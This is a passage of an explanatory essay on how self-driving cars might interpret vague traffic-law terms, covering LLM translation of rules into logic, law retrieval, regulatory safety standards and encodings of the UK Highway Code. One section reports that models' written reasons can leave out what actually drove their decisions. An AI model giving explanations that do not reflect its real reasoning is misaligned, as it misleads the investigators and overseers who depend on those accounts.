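The definitions so far cover only the facts that somebody thought to list. A language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text, can apply a word such as "obstruction" to a described scene without a list. If the description mentions a tow truck hooked up to the delivery van, a current model will probably advise the car to wait, although no programmer wrote an exception for tow trucks. Developers have tried having a model translate the rules into logic before the car goes on the road, or find and apply the relevant rule during the drive. Some let a model drive and have it write out its reasons before it acts.

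### Translating rules before deployment

TR2MTL, an early system from 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from the German regulations and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

More recently, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 twenty rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions. They asked for Prolog, a programming language that consists of facts and if-then rules. Their prompt takes the model through four steps:

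1. Pick out who does what, under which conditions and exceptions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it.
2. Describe the traffic scene that the rule presupposes, including what it leaves unsaid, such as that the line separates two directions of traffic.
3. Express this in logical statements, reusing a supplied list of 60 where possible.
4. Print the code with a short explanation.

One of the rules forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. In simplified form, the translation is:

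driver and vehicle driving on lane 1 ∧ lane 2 adjacent and oncoming ∧ solid white line between them ∧ driver overtakes by using lane 2 ⇒ [F] overtake

This looks right, but it covers the delivery van only if a parked van counts as "driving on" a lane. A simpler prompt in the same study has the model treat "driving on" and "use lane" as equivalent, and a parked van certainly uses a lane. An engineer could easily overlook that choice because it's hidden in the name of an atom.

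People checked the translations by hand and found 15 of the 20 correct. The simpler prompt, which contained 19 worked examples, produced 12 correct translations. When someone first rewrote the rules in a restricted form of English, the model got 11 right. The four-step prompt did better than the simpler one on four rules and worse on one, so its lead is weak evidence that the four steps help.

On ten of the rules, at least one method was right and at least one was wrong, so a developer could find many mistakes by running several methods and looking for differences. However, all three methods failed on three rules, and a comparison might not reveal those mistakes.

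One of the failures involved the rule that a driver on a road with a solid line must not stop if he thereby obstructs other traffic or leaves less than 3 metres to the line. The language model got this rule wrong with both prompts that started from the original wording, but right with the version in restricted English. Other traffic presumably needs the 3 metres to get past without crossing the line, so the courts had already partly defined "obstructs" in terms that a car can measure.

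The model had no such number for "safe". It produced an atom for a safe distance without specifying the distance, and Zin and colleagues conclude that a model can't set such thresholds by itself. It also turned "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition that didn't mention time, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until". It translated many exceptions correctly but didn't consistently record which of two conflicting rules prevails.

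The German highway project formalised 111 rules. If a quarter of translations are wrong, a set that size would contain about 28 mistakes. Models newer than GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, may well do better. Using a model saves most of the drafting, but a lawyer still has to read every rule, because a mistranslated rule can run just as smoothly as a correct one.

### Finding the rule that applies to a scene

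*Driving with Regulation*, a 2024 system, uses a language model while the car is driving. As Manas and colleagues describe it, one module retrieves the traffic laws that seem relevant, and the language model interprets what they require. For example, when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the law on school buses, and the model outputs a recommendation to stop, with a reason. LLaDA, also from 2024, used a language model to adapt a driving plan to local traffic rules. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) identifies delay and hallucination (confident output with no basis in the source) as problems with the retrieval approach.

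Retrieval can also go wrong before the model starts to reason. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and defined 227 tags for kinds of road feature, traffic participant and condition. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, which tags belonged to each provision. Without further training, it found 96 per cent of the right tags, but only 19 per cent of the tags it assigned were right. It often added the tag "intersection" to a provision that mentioned traffic lights, probably because the two usually occur together.

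Jian and colleagues improved this by training a short string of numbers for each tag, which they feed to the model along with the question. The model still found 95 per cent of the right tags, and 76 per cent of those it assigned were now right. The system retrieves a provision for a scene if

*K* ⊆ *Q*,

where *K* is the set of tags on the provision and *Q* the set of tags on the scene, including the broader categories above them. In other words, every condition of the provision has to be present.

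Suppose a provision has the tags "urban road" and "work zone". If the car's perception misses the work zone, *Q* lacks that tag and the system never retrieves the provision. An unnecessary tag on the provision can also prevent retrieval. If somebody has added "intersection", the system won't retrieve the provision at any work zone that isn't at an intersection. In both cases, the car receives fewer rules and gets no warning.

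The same model then had to state what a driver must and must not do in 896 combinations of scene tags. The main score measures the word overlap between its statements and reference answers written by people, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Method | Duties | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Best other retrieval method | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Retrieval with trained tags | 0.73 | 0.77 |

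The model scored low in the first row because it had trouble connecting the law to a scene. The scores don't mean that its training lacked the law, since it had done well on textbook questions from the driving-licence test.

The best scores are harder to interpret because they measure shared words. "Stop before the line" and "stop after the line" share three of their four words and would score 0.75, although a car that confused them would stop in the junction. A stricter score based on pairs of words was 0.59 for duties and 0.68 for prohibitions. Neither score measures how often a car could safely act on the result.

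Jian and colleagues also built a monitor and tried it on 20 self-driving systems in a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. It flagged 85 per cent of the systems for crossing lane markings illegally and more than half for failing to give way properly to emergency vehicles and others with priority. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but this doesn't show how many breaches it missed.

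The test scenes broke down into 104,608 stretches of driving but contained only 896 different combinations of tags, which may be the most useful finding for developers. They could remove the delay by running the model once for each combination, having a lawyer check the answers and storing them in the car. Jian and colleagues did part of this work when they attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 kilometres of mapped road in nine areas where driverless taxis operate. Mapping the requirements works well for lines, signs and lanes, but the car still needs its sensors to detect whether the van's driver has gone into a shop.

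### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some developers give the language model the camera images and let it propose the driving as well. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* describes an early system of this kind, RAG-Driver, which retrieves examples to guide a model that produces an explanation and predicts the controls. Such a model might write that the van is unloading, its driver's seat is empty and the oncoming lane is clear, and then output a path round the van. This is the training approach that Prakken described, with a written explanation added, so the concept of an obstruction can influence the driving although nobody has defined it.

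The same network produces the written reasons and the path, and nothing forces the path to follow from the reasons, so the reasons may not show why the car acted. Some evidence comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), a study of how models and people apply simple rules. The models' verdicts depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose. But in a sample of their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed the wording, even in cases that violated only the purpose, so the reasons largely left out something that affected the verdicts. The sample was small and had nothing to do with driving, but an investigator should be cautious about accepting a car's explanation after a crash.

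A developer can edit the model's stated reasons to test whether they affect the path it chooses. He changes "the driver's seat is empty" to "the driver has come back", lets the model continue from there and compares the paths. If the car still pulls out, the sentence had no influence on the decision. Passing such tests makes the reasons more credible, though only for the kinds of fact the developer tried.

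A language model also takes time to write its answer. Suppose it writes 30 words at 60 words a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters while the car is stopped behind the van, but it does matter when the man with the boxes steps out. Longer reasoning may not improve the answer either. When Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five newer models, most of them applied the rules in much the same way at every level.

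No one can prove that a network of this size will always choose a safe path. One remedy is to check each proposed action with a separate calculation. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model's decisions with reachability analysis, which works out where vehicles could get to within a certain time. Such a check can rule out collisions, given assumptions about other drivers like those behind the safe-distance formulas. It doesn't establish whether the van is an obstruction, so a car could still pass the check while wrongly driving round a queue at a red light.

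### Comparing models with ordinary speakers

All three uses assume that a model applies ordinary words roughly as people do. Legal scholars have tested this, partly because some American judges have begun to ask chatbots what words mean. In a 2020 survey, more than 2,800 people said whether things such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard were vehicles. Engel and McAdams, in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, put the same questions to GPT-3.5. They ran each prompt 100 times because they considered the spread of answers more informative than the most likely one.

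Kruse (2026) had the later model GPT-4o answer the survey as 2,835 participants with realistic backgrounds, and found no statistically significant difference between its answers and the human ones. This is encouraging, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that the answers match. The survey was also several years old by then, so GPT-4o may have learned from its published results, a concern Kruse discusses.

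Nunes and colleagues addressed that concern by writing new cases. Their four rules included a ban on vehicles in a park and a ban on dogs in a restaurant. The dog ban was meant to prevent disturbance, so a quiet guide dog breaks its wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. They gave published and new cases to 115 people and four models. In both sets of cases, the models' answers depended on both wording and purpose, as people's did. In a follow-up with four smaller models, they changed the instructions and reversed the answer scale. The correlation with people's average answers was always at least 0.77, and typically about 0.91.

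This could help with rules such as the one on solid lines, where wording and purpose can also come apart.

The results were much worse when researchers changed the question itself. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes that depend on the meaning of an ordinary word, such as whether a satellite navigation system is a car "accessory". The researchers asked about each dispute in nine wordings, including whether the policyholder was covered, whether he was not covered, and whether the model disagreed that he was covered. A model gave the same verdict in all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine wordings for 5 disputes and in at least eight for 68.

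Some of the wordings contain double negatives, which confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous on only a third of the disputes. With the plainest wording, GPT-4's answers accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in people's answers, the best result of any model.

Most of the 15 models were small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. *Speaking of Language* (2026) summarises later tests, in which leading commercial models were less sensitive to wording but still gave some implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. It suggests using models, if at all, to generate arguments for and against an interpretation.

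The two sets of results are compatible. Nunes and colleagues averaged many answers on a seven-point scale, and an average can stay stable even when single verdicts change. A car has to act on a single verdict, so the insurance study is closer to its situation. A developer could ask a model a question about the van in several wordings and treat any disagreement among the answers as "undecided".

Language models can agree on an interpretation even when people don't, so their agreement is limited evidence that the question is settled. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same answers from the Thai bar examination. Where the regulations didn't settle how to interpret the marking scheme, the examiners split two to one, but the marks from 22 of the 26 models fell in or near the majority's range. Nunes and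 colleagues likewise found less variation among a model's repeated answers than among people's. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses this kind of risk, using the example of whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" that a park may exclude. If a developer polled 26 models about such a case and took near-unanimity for certainty, the car would treat the question as settled even though people disagree about it.

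### A drafted definition and a fire hose

These findings support using language models for work that people can check before the car relies on it. In one design, a model drafts the definition, lawyers correct it, and a fixed monitor applies it on the road. If the monitor can't decide a case, the car defaults to cautious behaviour and the case is reviewed later. The fire hose example shows how this design would work and where it would fail.

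The developer first asks the model, in several wordings, which long, thin things a car should not drive over and which facts would change the answer. This uses the model's main strength, its wide background knowledge. Its training data probably included descriptions of fire hoses, hose ramps, power cables and the rubber tubes that count traffic, and it can list them faster than a committee could. A lawyer can reject an irrelevant suggestion in about a minute.

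Suppose the draft allows the car to cross a hose that lies flat, because no water is running through it. The lawyers strike this out, since the crew may turn the water on at any moment and the law in some places protects any hose without a ramp. They also add that a firefighter can direct the car across. The term "must not be driven over" then has two versions, like the terms in the German highway project:

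- *Necessary*: a long, thin object lies across the car's path, and the car has detected neither a ramp over it nor a firefighter directing the car across.
- *Sufficient*: the necessary condition holds, and the object visibly leads to a fire engine, a hydrant or a firefighter.

| What the car detects | Necessary | Sufficient | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose from a hydrant to a fire engine | True | True | Must not be driven over | Stop well short, find another route |
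| The same hose with a ramp over it | False | False | May be driven over | Cross slowly on the ramp |
| Low, dark object across the lane, nothing else in view | True | False | Undecided | Stop short, look again, ask a person |
| Strip of tar across the lane | False | False | May be driven over | Drive on |

The lawyers also have to decide whether the hose is an obstruction that entitles the car to cross a solid line. A hose across one lane usually continues across the other or leads to a fire engine in the road, so going round it could take the car into the middle of the crew's work. The lawyers therefore exclude hoses from the sufficient condition for "obstruction" unless a firefighter waves the car round. Without that signal, the car turns back.

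In the undecided case, the car stops far enough away to give the crew space and sends its images to a remote assistant. If no answer comes within a set time, the car turns round if it can, because a fire engine may be coming up behind it. The language model isn't used here, so its delay and inconsistent answers don't matter.

Reviewers later collect the undecided cases, and the model can sort them and draft an amendment. Suppose that one month's 200 undecided objects turn out to be 195 raised tar repairs and 5 hoses. An amendment that let the car drive over all of them would be right in 97.5 per cent of cases, but the car would run over five hoses. The reviewers should instead look for an observable feature that separates the two, perhaps a round cross-section, and test it on pairs of scenes that differ only in that feature. They then release a new version of the monitor, which stays fixed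 until the next review.

This design partly gives up the model's greatest advantage, its ability to handle an unforeseen case when it arises. The car will stop for some harmless things that a driving model would have recognised, but an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than a damaged hose.

The monitor still fails if the perception software confidently mistakes a hose for tar. An onboard language model could help if it were allowed to make the car more cautious but never less. It would connect the dark strip with the fire engine and smoke elsewhere in the scene, and change "may be driven over" to "undecided".

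The model would usually have time to answer. A car at 50 km/h that responds in 1 second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 38 metres to stop. If the fire engine comes into view when the strip is 100 metres away, the model has about four and a half seconds. A false alarm would make the car stop unnecessarily, which is harmless in a side street but not on a motorway, so the developer also has to decide on which roads the model may stop the car.

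## Deciding who settles the meaning and publishing it for machines

The lawyers who corrected the definition for fire hoses worked for the developer, so their decisions bind only the developer. Only a court can settle what a statute means, as Bhuiyan and colleagues conceded about their Queensland encoding.

Courts rarely help an engineer before the car goes on the road, because they decide one case at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. A ruling that a certain van was an obstruction seldom gives a numerical threshold that applies to other vans. In the meantime, companies and officials can read the same law differently. In 2021 San Francisco raised concerns about where Cruise's driverless taxis, which could themselves be obstructions, would stop for passengers, and Cruise replied that double-parking was legal.

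### Two teams and two Nevada rules

Motional develops the rulebooks described earlier, and Kontrol makes software for checking whether cars obey traffic law. To find out how much careful readings of the same rule can differ, the two companies agreed on a template and then separately translated two Nevada rules into formal ones. One rule covers yielding at an intersection and leaves a lot to judgement, while the other covers turn signals and contains numbers.

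The yielding rule doesn't define yielding. An engineer could treat the whole intersection as the area of conflict, so that the second car has to stay out until the first has left, or only the patch of road where their paths overlap. The same drive may be lawful under only one of these readings. A car that applies the rule while driving also has to predict the other vehicle's path, and many companies have their own method for that.

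Nevada drivers must signal for at least the last 100 feet before a turn in a business or residential district, and for 300 feet elsewhere. Even with exact distances, the teams differed. Motional looked for the rule's purpose and used other sources to add a maximum signalling distance, while Kontrol kept to the text and added none. A driver who has just turned into a block less than 100 feet long can't obey the rule when turning again at the end of it. Another Nevada rule limits travel in a centre turn lane to 200 feet before a left turn, which on one reading conflicts with the 300-foot signalling requirement.

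Two teams and two rules are a very small sample, but the turn-signal rule shows that people can interpret a rule differently even when its text includes a number.

Choices like these affect everyone on the road, so there is a good case for treating them as public policy rather than leaving them to each developer. It is less clear which public body should make them. National and international bodies regulate how manufacturers build vehicles, while American states, counties and cities make most of the rules for driving them. Once software does the driving, how a car yields is part of its design, so both kinds of body have a claim to regulate it.

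*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) calls the distance between these two bodies of law the "semantic normative gap". A manufacturer has to fit brakes that meet detailed technical standards, but doesn't have to ensure that anyone uses them properly. The driver has to brake when reasonable care requires it, which takes knowledge of the social world as well as the physical one. The developer of a self-driving car has to satisfy both kinds of rule, and the technical standards don't specify how meeting them produces careful driving.

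### Official definitions of a safe vehicle

Public bodies have mostly tried to define "safe" for the vehicle as a whole. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The Act requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles as a guide to applying this test. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads become safer than they would be without them.

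In October 2026 the statement was still a draft. The law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports ten proposed principles and gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before it takes effect.

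"Careful and competent" comes from the law on human drivers. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study for the government, describes it as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that people in the study's workshops often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but could easily describe how such a driver behaves. One suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark.

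The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through his own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The first is about how somebody drives, the second is about who is to blame, and the third is about how many crashes there are. Everyone who replied to the Commissions wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the rest.

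The government chose the first and proposes to describe it through five kinds of behaviour: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It adds principles specific to automated vehicles, such as staying within the limits of the authorisation. Two British agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority more neatly defines a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which gives assessors a group of real people whose driving they can watch.

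*Automated vehicles* also justifies this approach by reasoning that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This doesn't necessarily follow. An examiner sees only a sample of a candidate's driving, but can generalize from it because people are fairly consistent in what they notice. Software can do well in the same sample and still have a fault that no person has. Uber's software, for example, discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

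The Act's second aim covers effects on other people's driving. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that human drivers may become more aggressive around cars that seem too cautious. A self-driving car that waits behind every delivery van could therefore make the street more dangerous, even if it drives carefully itself.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses nearly the same standard. According to *Automated vehicles*, it requires the driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation was awaiting adoption when the British government published its draft in June 2026, and the government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if adopted. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, justify their test methods and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free from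 unreasonable risk. Regulation 157 on lane keeping specifies a reaction time and a braking rate for its careful driver, but the new regulation describes its general standard without such figures.

ISO 26262, the main international engineering standard on failures in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral ideas. This definition makes the value judgement explicit. In practice, because the public doesn't review safety documents, the company makes the judgement first and an approval authority decides whether to accept it.

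### Averages and individual manoeuvres

The third of the Law Commissions' standards, safer than the average driver, is the easiest to turn into a number. Crash counts are useful because injuries are what people most want to avoid, and because the counts include failures that no examiner thought to test for. They also don't penalise a car for driving unusually but safely.

The evidence for one operator, Waymo, is good. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's peer-reviewed research, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. The research found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers, and Waymo also claims 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A study of insurance claims, using Waymo data from 25.3 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury.

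These figures come from American roads, and the main comparison is with drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones. Outperforming that group is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. A new company has no such record when it first applies for permission.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen object that a good average doesn't make a vehicle safe. The average can hide risk that the vehicles have shifted onto particular people, and it doesn't excuse reckless driving on a particular occasion. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers kill 90 vehicle occupants and 10 pedestrians over a given distance, and that self-driving cars would kill 40 and 20. Total deaths would fall by 40 per cent, but pedestrian deaths would double.

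Waymo publishes separate figures for each kind of road user, which answers part of this objection. But someone could still ask about children, wheelchair users or the people who live near one bad junction. The cars have to drive further to produce meaningful figures for smaller groups.

The point about reckless driving is harder to answer with better statistics. A court wouldn't acquit someone of running a red light because he had driven for thirty years without a crash. The car also can't use an average directly to decide whether to pass the van. A developer could turn the average into a limit on the risk of each pass, but the car would then need to estimate that risk reliably, which is the difficult part.

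Britain's framework uses both kinds of evidence. The minister considers the vehicle's behaviour before authorising it, and must then assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. This division is sensible because behaviour can be tested before any crashes happen, and crashes can reveal faults that the tests missed.

### The Highway Code as a program

A car could not compute any of these definitions. Researchers have also tried to publish the driving rules themselves in a form that machines can use, and several teams have chosen the UK Highway Code. Its rules with "must" are based on legislation, while those with "should" are advice, though a court can consider a driver's failure to follow them.

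Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. One of their examples is rule 171. At a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line, a driver must stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. In the notation used earlier, their encoding is:

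at the junction ∧ sees a stop sign ∧ sees a solid white line across the road ⇒ [O] stop behind the line

The printed rule omits the safe gap. Nothing in it ends the duty to stop either, because all three conditions can still hold after the car has stopped at the line. By itself, the rule could keep the car there indefinitely.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) have the car first stop at the same junction and then query the program for permission to enter. They acknowledge that people know how to apply the Code's more nuanced terms, but that software may need extra common-sense rules for them. Somebody would therefore still have to write the rule for a safe gap.

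Their work is more original on who judges a breach. In the simulation, a camera records a possible violation, such as a car crossing on red. A separate program called the validator, which stands in for a police officer or judge, decides whether to penalise it. An ambulance, for example, may have a good reason to cross on red. In the later version, by Sartor and Wyner, the validator also receives the car's account of the scene and its reasoning.

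The obvious weakness of that version is that a car running late could exempt itself from the stop rule until the validator disagreed. The printed code exempts a vehicle that has any justification at all, and the paper lists time constraints among the goals that can serve as one. Sartor and Wyner call this part a proof of concept. Still, they are right to put the final verdict outside the car.

### A separate adviser

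Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, keep the rules in a separate program that the car can consult. They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, since some of the originals needed splitting and others didn't apply to self-driving cars. The car sends the adviser its beliefs about the scene, its intentions and the context, which is either standard driving or an emergency. A rule applies if

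*B*ᵣ ⊆ *B*, *I*ᵣ ⊆ *I* and *c*ᵣ = *c*,

where *B*, *I* and *c* are the beliefs, intentions and context that the car sent, and *B*ᵣ, *I*ᵣ and *c*ᵣ are those in the rule. The adviser returns a list of actions, each with the label "must" or "should", and the car decides what to do with them. In one test the answer took about a thousandth of a second.

One simulated car followed all the advice, while a second, called "morally bankrupt", followed only the actions labelled "must". The second car turned right in front of oncoming traffic. A developer who encoded only the binding rules would therefore leave out much of what makes driving safe.

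With a separate adviser, a regulator can inspect the rules without seeing the manufacturer's source code, and a company can replace the rules when its cars enter another country. But the car decides whether a vague term applies before it sends the adviser a belief such as "roadAheadClear". One company's car might send this belief when 60 metres of road are free, and another's only at 160 metres. On a road with 100 metres free, only the first car would report that the road was clear. The regulator would see that both cars had followed their advice, but not why the advice differed.

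Some of the advice is just as vague. The adviser outputs a reminder that the car must show consideration for others, but Collenette and colleagues left the definition of "consideration" outside the scope of their work.

### "May", "should" and "must"

Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, developed a language that lawyers, engineers and testers can all read. A rule has the form "IF a condition holds, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies". They take many of the terms from standard lists of road features and driving behaviour, so testers can match each rule with suitable test scenes.

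Irvine and colleagues' version of the overtaking rule requires the road to be "Clear" ahead and the gap in front of the slower vehicle to be "Suitable". These terms restate the original's "sufficiently clear" and "a suitable gap" without defining them. Their language accepts both "distance to junction is sufficient" and "distance to junction is greater than 10m", and they point out that a tester can check only the second without more information. The language therefore allows a rule to include a number but does not supply one.

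The Code's rules on fog lights show why even a simple translation needs an official check. Drivers must not use fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. They may use them when it is, and must switch them off when it improves.

Collenette and colleagues changed this "may" to "should". Irvine and colleagues changed it to "must", so a driver who left his fog lights off in thick fog would break their version of the rule but not the original. Their ban on fog lights also applies only in fog, so a car could use them on a clear night.

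Both teams also left out the distance in Rule 226, which explains that visibility is seriously reduced "generally when you cannot see for more than 100 metres". Both encodings name the term without defining it, although this is one of the few places where the Code defines a vague term.

### Boolean rules and a seat-belt mistake

McLachlan and colleagues wrote traffic rules first in structured English and then as Boolean equations, in which every statement is true or false. They used these and a kind of flow chart to check three cars against 23 UK road rules. The rule on signalling is a good example. Let *A* mean that someone is in control of a vehicle, *B* that he intends to change course, stop or move off, and *C* that a signal now would mislead others. Then:

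- delay the signal = *A* ∧ *B* ∧ *C*
- signal now = *A* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*C*

*C* is again just a name, but they define it for one situation. A driver who means to pull off the road just after a side road on the same side should signal only after passing the side road. A car can observe that. This covers only part of the meaning of "misleading", but it's more than most of the other encodings provide.

Boolean equations suit the seat-belt rules better because those depend on exact ages and heights, but the printed version still contains a logical error. In the structured English, if no child seat is available, a child must wear an adult belt if he is at least three years old and either under 14 or under 1.35 metres tall. The equation joins all three conditions with "or", so it wrongly includes a two-year-old.

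The cars, built between 2018 and 2020, had driver assistance and needed a human driver, so the results are weak evidence about current driverless cars. But the explicit rules made the failures easy to describe. For example, the BMW's lane-change assistant would cross a double solid line in the centre of the road.

### Which encodings carry the meaning

LegalRuleML, a format from the standards organisation OASIS, can record who decided what a rule means. Someone encoding a rule can attach its legal source, its jurisdiction, the dates it is in force and the authority behind an interpretation. They can also store competing interpretations of the same provision and record which rules override others. A reader can then find out whose definition of a safe gap a car is using, though the format doesn't provide a definition itself.

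Digital traffic orders are much more complete, because they deal with simpler matters. British authorities use traffic orders to set local speed limits, restrict parking and close roads, and the Automated Vehicles Act allows ministers to require authorities to supply this information digitally. An order consists mainly of a place, a time, a type of vehicle and a restriction. A car could use it to tell whether a van may load in a particular street at ten in the morning. The car would still need a definition of "obstruction", because a van can load lawfully and still block the lane.

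| Attempt | Term | What the encoding supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Wyner | "Safe gap" | Nothing, in the printed rule |
| Collenette and colleagues | "Road ahead clear" | A name, which the car has to interpret |
| Irvine and colleagues | "Suitable" gap | A name, unless the author adds a number |
| McLachlan and colleagues | "Misleading" signal | A name, and a definition for one situation |
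| LegalRuleML | Any vague term | A name, with its source and who interpreted it |
| Digital traffic order | Speed limit or loading ban | The full content |

The encodings are most complete where the law was already precise. Someone with authority still has to define the vague terms, and there are three main ways to arrange that.

### Leaving the terms open

Lawmakers could keep words such as "safe" and "obstruction" as they are and let courts apply them to self-driving cars. A model law for American states takes roughly this approach. It calls for developers to provide sufficient evidence that their vehicles can comply with traffic law, but it does not specify what each rule means.

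Open legal terms can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and they have worked tolerably well for human drivers. But one driver's odd idea of a safe gap affects only the traffic around him, while a company copies its idea into every car it runs. Even if the law leaves a term open, the software has to contain some threshold or learned equivalent. The company chooses it, and the public may find out what it was only after a crash.

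### Publishing official thresholds

A public authority could instead publish the numbers. The Highway Code already does so for solid white lines. A driver may cross one, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. A self-driving car can measure whether a vehicle is stationary, so it doesn't have to decide whether the vehicle is an obstruction.

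However, vehicles queuing at a red light are stationary too. Only the word "necessary" prevents the car from driving round them, so even with the number, someone must still judge what is necessary. A fixed number can also be wrong for the traffic. For example, most drivers in congestion broke the Chinese 50-metre rule.

Singapore has taken a partial step towards official thresholds with a technical reference that makes certain road rules more exact. The reference also identifies rules that don't apply to self-driving cars, such as checking the mirror before changing lanes. In Britain, the developer Five AI proposed a complete "digital highway code". The Law Commissions replied that one might be desirable but would be "extremely difficult to produce", and later recommended a forum in which developers and government could discuss how the rules should apply.

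Whoever sets the thresholds also decides who has to wait for whom. If the official gap for pulling out in front of a cyclist is short, the cyclist will do more of the braking. There is a precedent in the United States, where the car lobby promoted the idea of the "jaywalker" in the 1920s and many states then wrote it into law. Companies know far more than cycling or disability groups about what their cars can do, so a forum made up mostly of engineers would probably favour the companies even if everyone acted in good faith.

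### Approving the developer's definition

Under the third policy, each developer declares its definitions and a public authority approves or rejects them. For the van, a company might declare that a vehicle is an obstruction if it has been stationary for a minute with nobody in the driver's seat and no queue in front of it. The authority could test this definition on pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, ask why the company chose a minute, and publish the result. After a crash, investigators could compare the car's log with the declaration.

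This uses the company's knowledge of its own sensors without letting the company make the final decision. It also allows for differences between vehicles, because a gap long enough for a quick car may be too short for a slow one. In Britain, it could become part of authorisation, whose details the government has not yet settled.

A company could declare a sensible definition but run software that doesn't follow it. Collenette and colleagues' adviser depends on the car reporting its beliefs truthfully, and they mention Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests than in ordinary use. The authority would have to test the car as well as read the document. Some systems learn to drive from examples and contain no definition to declare. Their developers could instead declare a monitor that checks the car's behaviour, and accept responsibility whenever the car fails the check.

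Declaration seems the best of the three for "obstruction" and for most judgements about a safe pass, provided that the authority sets minimum requirements and publishes what it approves. Official numbers are better for assumptions that everyone on the road shares, such as the hardest braking that a following car has to allow for, because this concerns how other people's vehicles behave and has little to do with the company's own design. Courts should remain free to disagree with both. Approval could count as evidence that a company acted reasonably, but it shouldn't settle the case.

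If a court disagrees, somebody has to replace the definition in every car that uses it. This can be quick. Waymo finished updating the software and maps across its fleet about two weeks after one of its cars hit the utility pole in Phoenix. But the authority can confirm that the old definition is gone only if each version has a number and a date and each car records which version it is running.
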